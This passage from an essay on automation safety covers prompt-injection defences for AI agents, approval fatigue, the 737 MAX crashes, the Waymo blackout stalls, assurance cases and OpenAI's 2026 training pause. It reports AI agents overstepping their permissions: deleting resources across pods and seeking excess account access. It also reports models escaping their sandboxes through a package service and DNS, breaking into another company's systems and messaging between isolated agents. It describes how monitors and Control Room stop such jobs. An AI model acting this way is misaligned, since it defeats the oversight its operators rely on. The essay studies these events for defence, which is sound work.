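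Other designs aim to let the agent continue when a rule blocks the task, which the survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) calls controlled continuation. *APPA* (2026) offers the agent approved recovery routes instead of stopping it, and reports completing 64 to 91 percent of tasks with no successful attack in 1,320 protected runs. These figures come from different tests than AgentDojo, so they are not comparable with AgentDojo results. *SecureClaw* completed 59 of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, twice as many as CaMeL in the same comparison, but let a few attacks through.

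CaMeLoT keeps CaMeL's rules and checks the plan against them before it runs, using a model checker like those Amazon's engineers use. Suppose a company forbids disconnecting a computer from its network without the security team's approval. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when it reached that step, possibly after a long investigation. CaMeLoT detects it before the plan starts and gives the privileged model an example of what would go wrong, so that the model can add the missing step. The task can then be completed only if some permitted plan exists. The checker also simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

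### Exceptions that go to the user

When a policy refuses an action, a designer can end the task or let the user decide. Kolluri and colleagues studied the second option. They started from FIDES, a Microsoft design whose planning model may read untrusted text but then loses permission to take sensitive actions on its own. Its developers reported a modest loss of completed tasks in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). Kolluri and colleagues added a planner, Prudentia, that knows the rules and tries to avoid breaking them. They counted how many AgentDojo tasks each agent could finish without asking the user for anything, here with the model o3-mini:

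| Agent | Tasks finished with no approval |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action | 24.3% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 59.1% |

On this measure, strict permissions let the agent do more alone. Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier evaluations were unfair because they compared protected agents working alone with unprotected ones that in effect had unlimited approvals. The criticism is fair for products such as GitHub Copilot, which ask before most actions anyway. But for someone who would otherwise let an agent run without asking, strict permissions save no approvals, and the agent still completes fewer tasks.

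Approval also changes what the design guarantees. Every action now either satisfies its policy or has the user's consent, and the security of approved actions depends on the user's judgement. No attack succeeded in the experiments, but the researchers assumed that the user would recognise and stop every malicious action. In the budget file example, the second rule refuses both Bob's address, if he has no access yet, and an attacker's. The user receives the same kind of request in both cases and may have only the address to tell them apart. Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing the user where the data came from, using labels that an attacker cannot alter, but leave the design of this display to future work.

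Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of text instead of approving each action based on it. For an email with a to-do list of ten items, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But if an attacker has added an eleventh item, the endorsement covers that too. Separate requests would give the user another chance to notice it, although people who see many requests may start to approve them without much thought.

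## How automation affects the people who must take over

A user who approves an agent's actions is a backup for the automation, much as a pilot is for an autopilot. Both arrangements assume that someone who has mostly been watching can judge well or act quickly when needed. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave the classic reasons for doubting this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft.

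### The ironies of automation

Designers often automate a process because they consider its human operators unreliable. They then leave the operators the tasks they couldn't automate, usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both tasks.

Taking over requires manual skill. When experienced operators move a process to a new setting, they make few adjustments and the output changes smoothly. Beginners overcorrect, so the output swings above and below the target. These skills fade without use, so an operator who has spent years watching may overcorrect like a beginner and be unable to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault or from their own correction. Yet people take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

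Operators also need to know how the process behaves, which they learn by controlling it and seeing the results. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that their successors would never acquire those skills. Learning the plant's current state takes time too. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who must step in within seconds doesn't have time to do this.

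Monitoring is harder than it looks. Vigilance studies had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person can and takes more factors into account, the person can only judge whether those decisions look roughly acceptable.

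The most reliable automation may therefore need the most investment in training, because its operators get the least practice. Amazon's engineers were in this position when they had to repair by hand the records that software normally updates. Bainbridge's paper is an argument built on earlier studies, so it does not establish how fast skills fade or how much longer an unpractised person takes to respond. Operators who deal with frequent alarms are an exception in the paper, because they get plenty of experience.

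### Approving an agent's actions

Anyone who supervises a coding agent now faces the monitoring problem. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask users for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approved 97 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone is weak evidence of inattention, because most of the requests were probably harmless.

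Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. A classifier, an AI model that checks each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

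Bainbridge would have expected the decline, but fatigue can't explain most of the errors, because the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early on. The testers may have been less careful than developers protecting their own files. Anthropic commissioned the study and had an interest in the result, because it was about to make the classifier the default. Still, people would have to do more than six times better in real projects to match the classifier. The result is a problem for permission designs that send refused actions to the user. Kolluri and colleagues assumed the user would stop every malicious action, but these testers stopped about one dangerous command in seven.

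Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the classifier. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm.

Claude Code users rejected 39 percent of the plans it presented, but only 3 percent of its individual permission requests. Some users probably changed their minds rather than caught an error, but the rejections at least show that people read the plans. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point turned off the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, much as pilots switched off older collision warnings that gave too many false alarms.

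Under the new default, the classifier reviews each action, and when it blocks one, the agent looks for another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic also recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Both arrangements may be sensible, but they leave people with the hardest cases and less practice at the easy ones, as Bainbridge predicted.

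### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Their crews had far less time to act than a developer, who can take a minute to read a command. *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (Dekker and Woods, 2024) treats the accidents as a case of literal-minded automation. Such automation cannot tell whether its model of the world matches its actual situation, so it can take an action that would be right only in a different situation.

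The system was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Boeing added it because the aircraft's larger engines tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, was already high. If that angle gets too high, the wing stalls and loses lift. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the angle. When the reading was high, MCAS lowered the nose by moving the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail. It acted only in manual flight with the flaps retracted.

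The left sensor was wrong on both flights. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives the difference between the left and right sensors as about 20 degrees on the Lion Air flight and 59 degrees on the Ethiopian Airlines flight. MCAS therefore pushed down the nose of an aircraft that was climbing normally.

Dekker and Woods call automation "strong" if it has the authority to act by itself and "silent" if people cannot easily see what it is doing. MCAS was both strong and silent. It moved the stabilizer for up to ten seconds at a time and started again five seconds after the pilot corrected the movement. Before the first crash, neither the pilots' manuals nor their training mentioned it by name.

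MCAS was also difficult to stop. Pulling back on the control column normally stops a stabilizer that is wrongly pushing the nose down, because the column operates a cutoff switch under the cockpit floor. Boeing disabled that switch while MCAS was active because MCAS was meant to work when the pilot was pulling back. Barshi, Degani and colleagues, in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, point out that pulling back would stop the stabilizer if the autopilot had failed, but not if MCAS was responsible. The designers could predict the result, but a pilot who did not know which system was acting could not.

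Three crews faced this fault, two of them in the same aircraft:

| Flight | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the accident | Countered several activations, switched off the electric control of the stabilizer, and used the hand wheel for the rest of the flight | Landed safely |
| Lion Air 610 | The captain countered more than 20 activations with a thumb switch, then handed control to the first officer, who corrected too little | 189 deaths |
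| Ethiopian Airlines 302 | Switched off the electric control with the nose still too heavy, then apparently switched it back on, after which MCAS acted again | 157 deaths |

The Ethiopian crew had guidance, issued after the first accident, that told pilots to switch off the electric control and use the hand wheel. But Dekker and Woods explain that the aircraft was by then flying too fast for the pilots to turn the wheel against the force of the air on the tail. The guidance failed because it did not cover that situation.

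After the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, many people said that the automation had not failed, because its software, MCAS, had responded correctly to its input. Dekker and Woods reject this account, which leaves out the sensor, the alerts and the pilots' means of control. A proof that MCAS lowered the nose whenever the sensor reading passed a threshold would only have confirmed the behaviour that caused the crashes. The claim that the software worked correctly is also open to dispute, as the US House committee that investigated the aircraft headed one section of its report "MCAS Did Not Meet Its Own Design Requirements".

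### What certification assumed about pilots

When Boeing assessed the risk of MCAS activating when it should not, it assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem, immediately correct the stabilizer and follow a memorised procedure, all without exceptional skill. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed such assumptions. Partly because of them, Boeing classed the hazard as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic" and so carries weaker safety requirements.

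Boeing had pilots test the hazard in a simulator, but the tests reproduced only the stabilizer's movement, not the faulty sensor that caused it. In the real flights, the false reading also set off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the left and right instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. The captain of Lion Air 610 understandably began with the checklist for unreliable airspeed. The first officer had trouble finding it, which Barshi and colleagues see as a likely symptom of stress. The NTSB concluded that none of the three crews reacted as Boeing had assumed.

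Boeing assumed that pilots would react in about four seconds. CBS News reports that one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to the problem in a simulator in 2012, and found the condition "catastrophic". An activation lasted about ten seconds, so a pilot who reacted in four would stop it less than halfway through, while one who took ten would let it run to the end. One test pilot is a tiny sample, but the result should at least have prompted tests with more pilots. The FAA never heard about the early simulator trials, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*.

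The safety argument depended on the pilots reacting as assumed, just as the proof for the Paris platform doors depended on the sensor being undisturbed. But in Paris, a trial checked how often disturbances occurred. Boeing and the FAA have both suggested that the 737 MAX complied with the regulations. In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the committee's majority staff took this as evidence that the regulations were flawed.

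The NTSB asked the FAA to require manufacturers to consider every alert that might accompany a failure, and to develop proper methods for testing assumptions about pilots. The choice of pilots for these tests also matters, because a test pilot may react differently from an airline crew on an ordinary working day. An industry group addressed that choice in GAMA's *Role & Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluation & Tests* (2025), more than seven years after the first crash.

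### How often crews prevent harm

Studies implicate human error in up to 80 percent of accidents, and some companies use this figure to argue for removing pilots altogether. In *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) object that airlines and regulators collect much data on errors and hardly any on the occasions when people kept a flight safe. The NASA team cites an industry and government working group's finding that crews deal with an aircraft malfunction on 20 percent of flights, and adds that in most cases they recover smoothly.

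Commercial jets made about 244 million departures worldwide from 2007 to 2016 and had 388 accidents. If the 20 percent figure holds for all these departures, crews handled a malfunction on nearly 49 million flights. Not all of these flights would have ended in accidents without the crew's help, because many malfunctions are minor and automation might have coped with some of the rest. Kramer, in a paper on a joint simulator experiment by NASA and the FAA, notes that little or no data exist on how many accidents crews avert. The experiment compared how two-pilot crews, reduced crews and single pilots dealt with six abnormal events, including a hydraulic leak. This comparison can measure what a second pilot contributes, but not how the aircraft would do with no pilot. The 80 percent figure has a similar weakness, since it doesn't measure what a machine would have done in the pilot's place.

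Holbrook and colleagues also describe an analysis of more than 10 million flights into 32 American airports. Only 12.4 percent kept fully to the published arrival path, within 300 feet of the specified altitudes and a mile of the route. Some of the deviations may have been sensible responses to storms or traffic, and others may have occurred because the procedures fit poorly. The researchers cannot tell which from flight data alone, so they recommend also asking pilots why they acted as they did.

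People sometimes make matters worse. Barshi and colleagues mention two airliners, Northwest 255 in 1987 and Spanair 5022 in 2008, that crashed just after take-off because they were not properly configured for it. In 2009 the crew of Air France 447 could not work out from a succession of failure messages that the airspeed probes were blocked, and the aircraft crashed into the Atlantic.

Lion Air 610 shows how easily a crew can undo a helpful action they don't understand. The crew retracted the flaps, as pilots normally do after take-off, which allowed MCAS to push the nose down. The captain then extended the flaps again, which disabled MCAS for almost two minutes. The aircraft could have landed safely if the flaps had stayed extended, but the crew retracted them because nobody on board knew why extending them had helped.

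### Too many requests for help in San Francisco

Waymo's driverless taxis can request help from a person over a network. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they also request confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to proceed, and wait for an answer.

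Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog. Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a later filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). Signals began to fail around noon without causing the cars much trouble. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above their usual volume and answers slowed, so some cars sat at intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

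Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96 percent of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo adds that ordinary traffic caused some of the stops. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, SFCTA's account of a March 2026 city hearing, refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this figure appears to count stops rather than cars.

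So by Waymo's own account, requests exceeded what its remote staff could handle promptly. It is unclear by how much, because Waymo declined to tell the hearing how many remote operators it has for each car. Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo denies using remote drivers after Senate testimony goes viral*, reports that about 70 assistants are on duty at any time. If the 7,000 crossings had been spread evenly from noon until the service stopped, there would have been about 20 a minute. Even if every crossing had prompted a request, 70 assistants could have spent three and a half minutes on each. They could probably have managed that steady flow, but in a power cut many requests arrive at once, and the same assistants presumably also had to look after cars in other cities.

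The *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) give the city's account of the consequences for people who did not work for Waymo. Emergency dispatchers, who already had about 40 percent more calls than usual, rang Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. Emergency workers moved at least four cars themselves, twice as many as Waymo knew about.

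Stopping to ask is a cautious choice for a single car, but when hundreds of cars do it for the same reason, they block streets that ambulances need. The supposedly safe state then becomes a hazard, as the shut doors did at Clapham Common. Philip Koopman, a self-driving car expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. Waymo's explanation supports that reading, since the company said it had introduced the confirmation requests early on, when it ran fewer cars, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

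There had also been a warning during another emergency in June 2025, when dispatchers called the hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, and got no effective response until the mayor texted Waymo.

### Whether AI can do some of the adapting

If people are slow, out of practice or too few, AI might do part of the adapting. The cars' handling of the 7,000 dark traffic signals is a partial example, though they were applying a rule that engineers had written for that situation. Coding agents come closer to improvising, because they look for another way when their first attempt fails.

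Anthropic describes three occasions on which its classifier blocked an unsafe action by one of its own agents. In one, an upload to an internal drive failed, so the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Another agent tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and delete resources in use for training AI models. A third needed read-only access to billing data but chose a role with full control of the account. After each block, the agent found a safer route or asked the user. Anthropic selected these examples, so they can't be used to estimate how often agents make such mistakes.

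All three agents were resourceful enough to find a way forward, but they needed a separate guard to rule out unacceptable methods. This combination seems promising for routine work, though it could cause difficulties in an emergency, because a guard that always blocked destructive actions would also block some remedies. Stopping thousands of processes is normally destructive, yet Amazon's engineers ended the collapse of their leasing system partly by restarting machines and emptying their queues.

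Diagnosis may be a safer first use of AI, because a wrong diagnosis does no damage until somebody acts on it. Amazon's AI assistant helped with diagnosis after the outage, though it misread some of the logs. A convincing test of AI as a responder would give agents unfamiliar failures in a realistic system and count the damage they caused as well as the recoveries. Even if agents did well, engineers who handed them most incidents would get less practice for the ones the agents could not resolve.

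### Keeping people able to take over

Bainbridge's advice depends on how fast a process can fail and how easily it can stop. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should do it automatically. If a failure develops within seconds, as in some nuclear reactors, only an automatic response is fast enough. If that response cannot be made reliable, the plant should not be built unless the consequences of failure are acceptable. Between these extremes, operators can gain time with responses they have practised until they can perform them without thinking. By this standard the 737 MAX was badly designed, because it required pilots to react within seconds to a combination of alarms they had never practised for.

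Bainbridge suggested that operators maintain their skills by controlling the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or by practising on a simulator where that is impractical. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so the training should teach general strategies for solving problems. Bainbridge found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. The idea resembles the rehearsals at NASA's Mission Control, and there is similarly little evidence for it.

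Displays can help as well. Automatic control often hides a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, so Bainbridge wanted automation to fail obviously. The NTSB recommended cockpit tools that show pilots which action matters most when several alerts sound at once, based on accident reports and on research showing that competing alerts narrow people's attention. But extra information does not always help. In a 1980 study that Bainbridge cites, people performed worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer's as well.

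Formal methods can also support the people who take over. Barshi and colleagues propose modelling both how a system works and what its user knows about it. Engineers can then search for pairs of states that look the same to the user but respond differently to the same action. The disabled cutoff switch on the 737 MAX creates such a pair. Designers who found it could have added a clear signal that MCAS was active, or at least trained pilots to expect it. The researchers built their model after the accidents, when they knew where to look, so it is not yet clear how many such conflicts the method would find in a new design.

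Another approach is to ask people for fewer decisions and save their attention for those that need it. Waymo now alerts its staff when requests about dark traffic signals rise suddenly, and can mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. Claude Code's classifier handles most of the requests that users were approving by habit. The experiment with 1,053 testers is the best evidence for this approach, but it measured whether dangerous commands got through, not whether people reviewed the remaining requests better.

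San Francisco's agencies want regulators to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet, and joint exercises to test them. An exercise could show how long dispatchers wait on the hotline when hundreds of cars stop at once, which the city otherwise learns only during an emergency. The state regulator has so far asked for less. While considering a later request from Waymo, staff at the CPUC (2026) asked for more information on how the company would keep riders safe during operational disruptions, and Waymo supplied it in May 2026.

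## Keeping an assurance argument valid after deployment

Waymo's confirmation requests became a liability as its fleet grew, although nothing in the software had broken. An assurance case, the structured argument for accepting a system, can go out of date in the same way. Engineers who finish it before launch and file it away may not notice when one of its assumptions stops being true.

### The parts of a case

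*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a robot that patrols a nuclear store and measures radiation at four points. A safety controller checks every command before it reaches the motors. The controller slows the robot if radiation exceeds a first limit, and if it exceeds a second, stops the robot where it is until someone retrieves it. In both states, the controller ignores the operator's commands.

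A small assurance case for this robot might contain the parts below. The controller's behaviour comes from the paper, but the tests, the doubt and the conditions for reopening the case are invented.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The robot never keeps driving above the second radiation limit |
| Argument | All commands pass through the controller, the controller orders a stop after every critical reading, and the motors obey |
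| Evidence | A model checker's search of every state the controller model can reach, and tests of the motors |
| Doubt | The radiation sensor may read too low |
| Answer to the doubt | Staff test the sensor against a known source before each patrol |
| Conditions for reopening | A failed sensor test, a stop that takes longer than it did in testing, or any change to the controller |

Engineers call a recorded doubt a defeater. It may concern the claim, for instance if a log shows the robot driving on through strong radiation, or the evidence, if the model checker turns out to have a bug. The doubt in the table concerns the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, because stopping after every critical reading doesn't help if the controller never receives the critical reading.

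More seriously, perhaps the robot shouldn't stop there. A robot that halts above the second limit stays in strong radiation, which may damage its electronics. The operator can't drive it out, so a person may have to go in. A model-checking proof that the robot stays put doesn't show that staying there is safe. Keeping the train doors shut at Clapham Common raised the same problem.

Bloomfield and Rushby think doubts of this kind deserve the most attention. They write that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to verify a system against its safety requirements, and they trace the failures to requirements that did not deal with every hazard. The distinction may be less clear than that, since it is disputed whether the 737 MAX's software met its own requirements. But if an assurance case consists mostly of proofs, its developers have probably put their effort in the wrong place.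 Bloomfield and Rushby similarly criticize Guaranteed Safe AI for covering, by their count, only three of the eight steps in engineering a critical system.

### Rigorous but open to revision

Bloomfield and Rushby were among the first to propose structured safety cases, and they call their stricter version Assurance 2.0. Its goal is an "indefeasible" argument, which means the people making it have searched thoroughly for doubts and know of none left that could credibly change the decision. They also record the smaller doubts that remain and their reasons for tolerating them.

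This standard is demanding, but it does not require certainty, and it allows for later revision. New facts cannot make a proved theorem false, but they can overturn the judgements about the world that an assurance case also contains, such as that a sensor reads correctly. If engineers have written down each doubt and its answer, their successors can see which new facts would matter.

Even a repair can raise new doubts. If engineers add a fire suppression system to protect an aircraft's electronics, they must consider what happens when that system fails or goes off by mistake. They then return to the hazard analysis and repeat the process until they find no new problems.

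Bloomfield and Rushby also want the rigour of an assurance case to match the importance of the decision as well as the danger of the system. A doubt that is tolerable when letting one robot patrol an empty store for a week may not be tolerable when licensing a thousand of them.

The search for doubts is the weak point. A team that wants to launch a product has a reason to stop looking early, and the less it looks, the easier it is to say that it knows of no remaining doubts. Outside reviewers can help, and a written case at least gives them specific claims to challenge.

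### Connecting a case to a running system

In a dynamic safety case, engineers link claims to measurements from the system in use, so that a bad measurement flags the claims that depend on it. This would replace much of the manual work. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite earlier research finding that people maintain most safety cases by hand, at high cost and with many errors, and tend to overestimate how much of the case a change affects.

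Their own proposal connects formal verification to a case in three phases:

1. Before use, model checkers verify the design, and software turns some of the results into a structured argument. Engineers mark the claims that depend on assumptions about the world.
2. During use, monitors watch those assumptions. If one fails, or if a numerical confidence score drops below a set level such as 0.95, the software marks the claim as reopened.
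3. After an update or a persistent alert, engineers sort the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. They then decide which to prove, simulate or review again, according to the cost and the danger.

The second phase keeps checking the assumptions behind a proof. In an earlier method that Abeywickrama and colleagues describe, engineers write an assumption about the environment once, in a form that both the model checker and the monitor can use. The monitor then checks the exact assumption the proof relies on, rather than a later paraphrase, but it can't check assumptions that nobody wrote down.

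The researchers have built only the first phase so far, and only part of it is automatic. When someone saves a file of properties, a plug-in reruns PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities, and rebuilds the matching part of the argument. Engineers have to link the results of the other model checker, FDR4, by hand and insert the markers that the later phases would use.

An automatically generated argument is also only as good as the properties in the file. The researchers describe one property as a guarantee that warning-level radiation always triggers the slow mode, but its formula requires only that the robot is in the slow mode at some point while radiation is at the warning level. A controller that failed to trigger the slow mode at the first warning but triggered it at the second could satisfy the formula. FDR4 checks a stronger property that covers every reading, so the robot's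 design may well be fine, but the plug-in would produce an equally well-formed argument from either property.

### What an update does to a proof

After an update, the old proof is still correct, but it applies to a system that is no longer in service. It is hard to tell from the size of the change how much this matters.

Whether a claim still holds after further training can depend on which parameter changes, not only on the size of the change. In the earlier two-unit network f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ between −0.1 and 0.1, the output never exceeds 0.2, which is within the limit of 0.3. If training raises the parameter that multiplies x₂ in the first unit from 1 to 1.2, the output becomes 2.2x₂, which is at most 0.22, and the claim still holds. If training instead raises the parameter that multiplies x₁ in that unit by the same amount, the output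 becomes 0.2x₁ + 2x₂, which can reach 0.42 and exceed the limit.

A margin can save some of the work of re-verifying a network after an update. If the old network's output stays at least 0.1 below the limit, the claim survives any update that changes the output by no more than 0.1 anywhere in the permitted range. But someone has to prove that bound on the change, which may be as hard as proving the original claim again for the updated network.

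Engineers could rerun the verifier after every update to the small collision-avoidance networks of ACAS Xu. That is much less practical for larger image classifiers, and nobody has a proof to rerun for a large language model. The alternative is to put the guarantee in a part of the system that the update does not change, such as a verified backup. Engineers can then replace the learned controller freely, unless that part relies on the AI for lane detection or some other function, since an update to the AI would then change it too.

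Companies can write such conditions into their procedures. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI has committed, under European Union rules, to consider at least every six months whether the safety reports on its most capable models need updating. It must revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or if connecting the model to new systems increases the risk. The second condition matters because a model can become more dangerous without any change to its parameters, for instance when a company gives it access to email.

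### Why operating experience cannot finish the job

Running the system, fixing every fault that appears and relying on the resulting record is not always an adequate substitute for much of this argument. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving cars, shows why with an example that compares two systems that are equally unreliable at the start. A "demand" is any occasion on which the system has to act correctly.

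| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of faults | 100 | 100,000 |
| How often each fault causes a failure | 1 in 100 million demands | 1 in 100 billion demands |
| Overall failure rate | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Failures in a billion demands | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Faults revealed | Nearly all | About 1% |
| Failure rate after fixing those faults | Close to zero | Still about 1 in a million |

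If a fault causes a failure with probability p on each demand, the chance that it appears at least once in n demands is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−np)

In system A, np is 10, so each fault has a 99.995 percent chance of appearing. In system B, np is 0.01 and the chance is just under 1 percent. If engineers repaired the cause of all 1,000 failures in system B, they would remove about 1,000 faults and leave about 99,000. They would need about 69 billion demands to reveal half of the faults.

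The engineers can at least find out which kind of system they have. In system A, each fault causes about ten failures, so the same causes keep coming back. In system B, almost every failure has a new cause. A standard method, due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, uses the share of failures whose cause has appeared only once to estimate how much of the failure rate comes from undiscovered faults. For system B the estimate is about 99 percent. From this the engineers can tell that they have barely started finding the faults, but not where the remaining ones are.

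A driverless car on public roads may resemble system B more than system A, because so many kinds of rare event can happen on a street. The example also assumes that conditions stay the same, that every repair works and that no repair adds a fault, all of which favour learning from experience.

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, critical systems often have to fail less than once in a billion demands. By the rule of three, showing this with 95 percent confidence would take about three billion demands without a failure, and an update would strictly speaking restart the count. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore also require a nearly complete understanding of how the system works. Systems that learn from data are not understood this well, so their assurance arguments have to rely more on guards and recovery plans.

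### OpenAI's pause

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, have no formal guarantee of how those models will behave overall and rely on written policies instead. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that such policies usually include conditions for halting development and procedures for updating the policy. OpenAI had to use both the halting conditions and the update procedures in 2026.

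日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports, from OpenAI's own account, that during a test of hacking ability in July, the company's models got around the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into systems at another AI company, Hugging Face. The models used an internal service for software packages as a route out and to pass messages between agents that were supposed to be isolated. In August OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause partly to the July incident and partly to early evidence that a coming model might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) adds that the company was rewriting its safety framework, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the risks it dealt with were still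 theoretical.

On 20 September, an agent working on a training task found another way to reach outside systems, sending questions to a chatbot through DNS, the internet's directory. A monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the job ran for about two and a half hours. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that an automatic shutdown should have ended the job but failed. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause, and added blocks in two independent layers.

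OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the arrangements that followed. The company now trains its frontier models without an internet connection, behind three barriers: a sandbox that restricts what each job may do, a virtual machine that separates the job from the underlying computer, and a network boundary around the whole cluster. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break through these barriers. OpenAI also monitors everything its frontier models produce in research. Each model undergoes a safety review before staff can use it in their ordinary work and another before its public release.

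OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system for stopping research jobs, and 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains how it works. The monitoring system sends Control Room the identity of a job that should stop. The next time the job requests output from a model, the servers check its permission and refuse the request. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the servers store recent permissions for a short time. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the servers refuse every request until it is working again. Researchers don't have to build a stop function into their own programs.

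The 35 seconds are measured from the order to stop, so stopping that quickly would not have shortened the 15 minutes that detection took in September. It would have shortened the two and a half hours if a person or the monitor had given the order promptly. In the new design, an alert about internet access stops the job automatically, which removes the wait for a human decision but relies more on the monitor. In October 2026, METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents after testing it.

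OpenAI has also begun to adopt safety cases. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published during the pause, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The paper calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes them hard to write as rigorously as in aviation. The paper gives guidelines for writing a safety case, so it should not count as evidence that a complete one exists.

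Anthropic took a different position in August. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic pointed to a 186-page risk report and said it did not need to pause work on its most capable models as long as its safeguards held. This claim has the right form because it includes a condition for reopening it. Its value depends on how reliably Anthropic would notice that a safeguard had stopped working.

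### Which measures are fixed and which adapt

OpenAI's measures mix limits that apply whatever the model does with judgements that people or monitors make at the time.

| Measure | Fixed limit | Judgement that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Training without internet access | Barriers block every known route | Finding the routes that nobody has thought of |
| Control Room | A stopped job gets no more output, and neither does any job if the system fails | Deciding which jobs to stop |
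| Monitoring | None | Telling harmful behaviour from harmless |
| Review between stages | No model moves on without one | Weighing the evidence |
| Pausing training | None | When to stop and when to resume |

None of the fixed limits is a formal guarantee. The September escape went through a misconfigured barrier, and nobody knew that the statement "no route leads from this computer to the internet" was false. Because that statement is precise and concerns ordinary equipment, engineers could plausibly prove it for a model of the network, though they would then have to show that the real network matched the model. This seems a much better use of formal methods than trying to prove that the AI is well behaved.

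OpenAI gave up something it could do without for a while, as Amazon's engineers did when they switched off automatic DNS updates. Refusing all requests when Control Room fails follows the same logic, because stopping research costs money but rarely endangers anyone. That default would be riskier for a model that a hospital was using.

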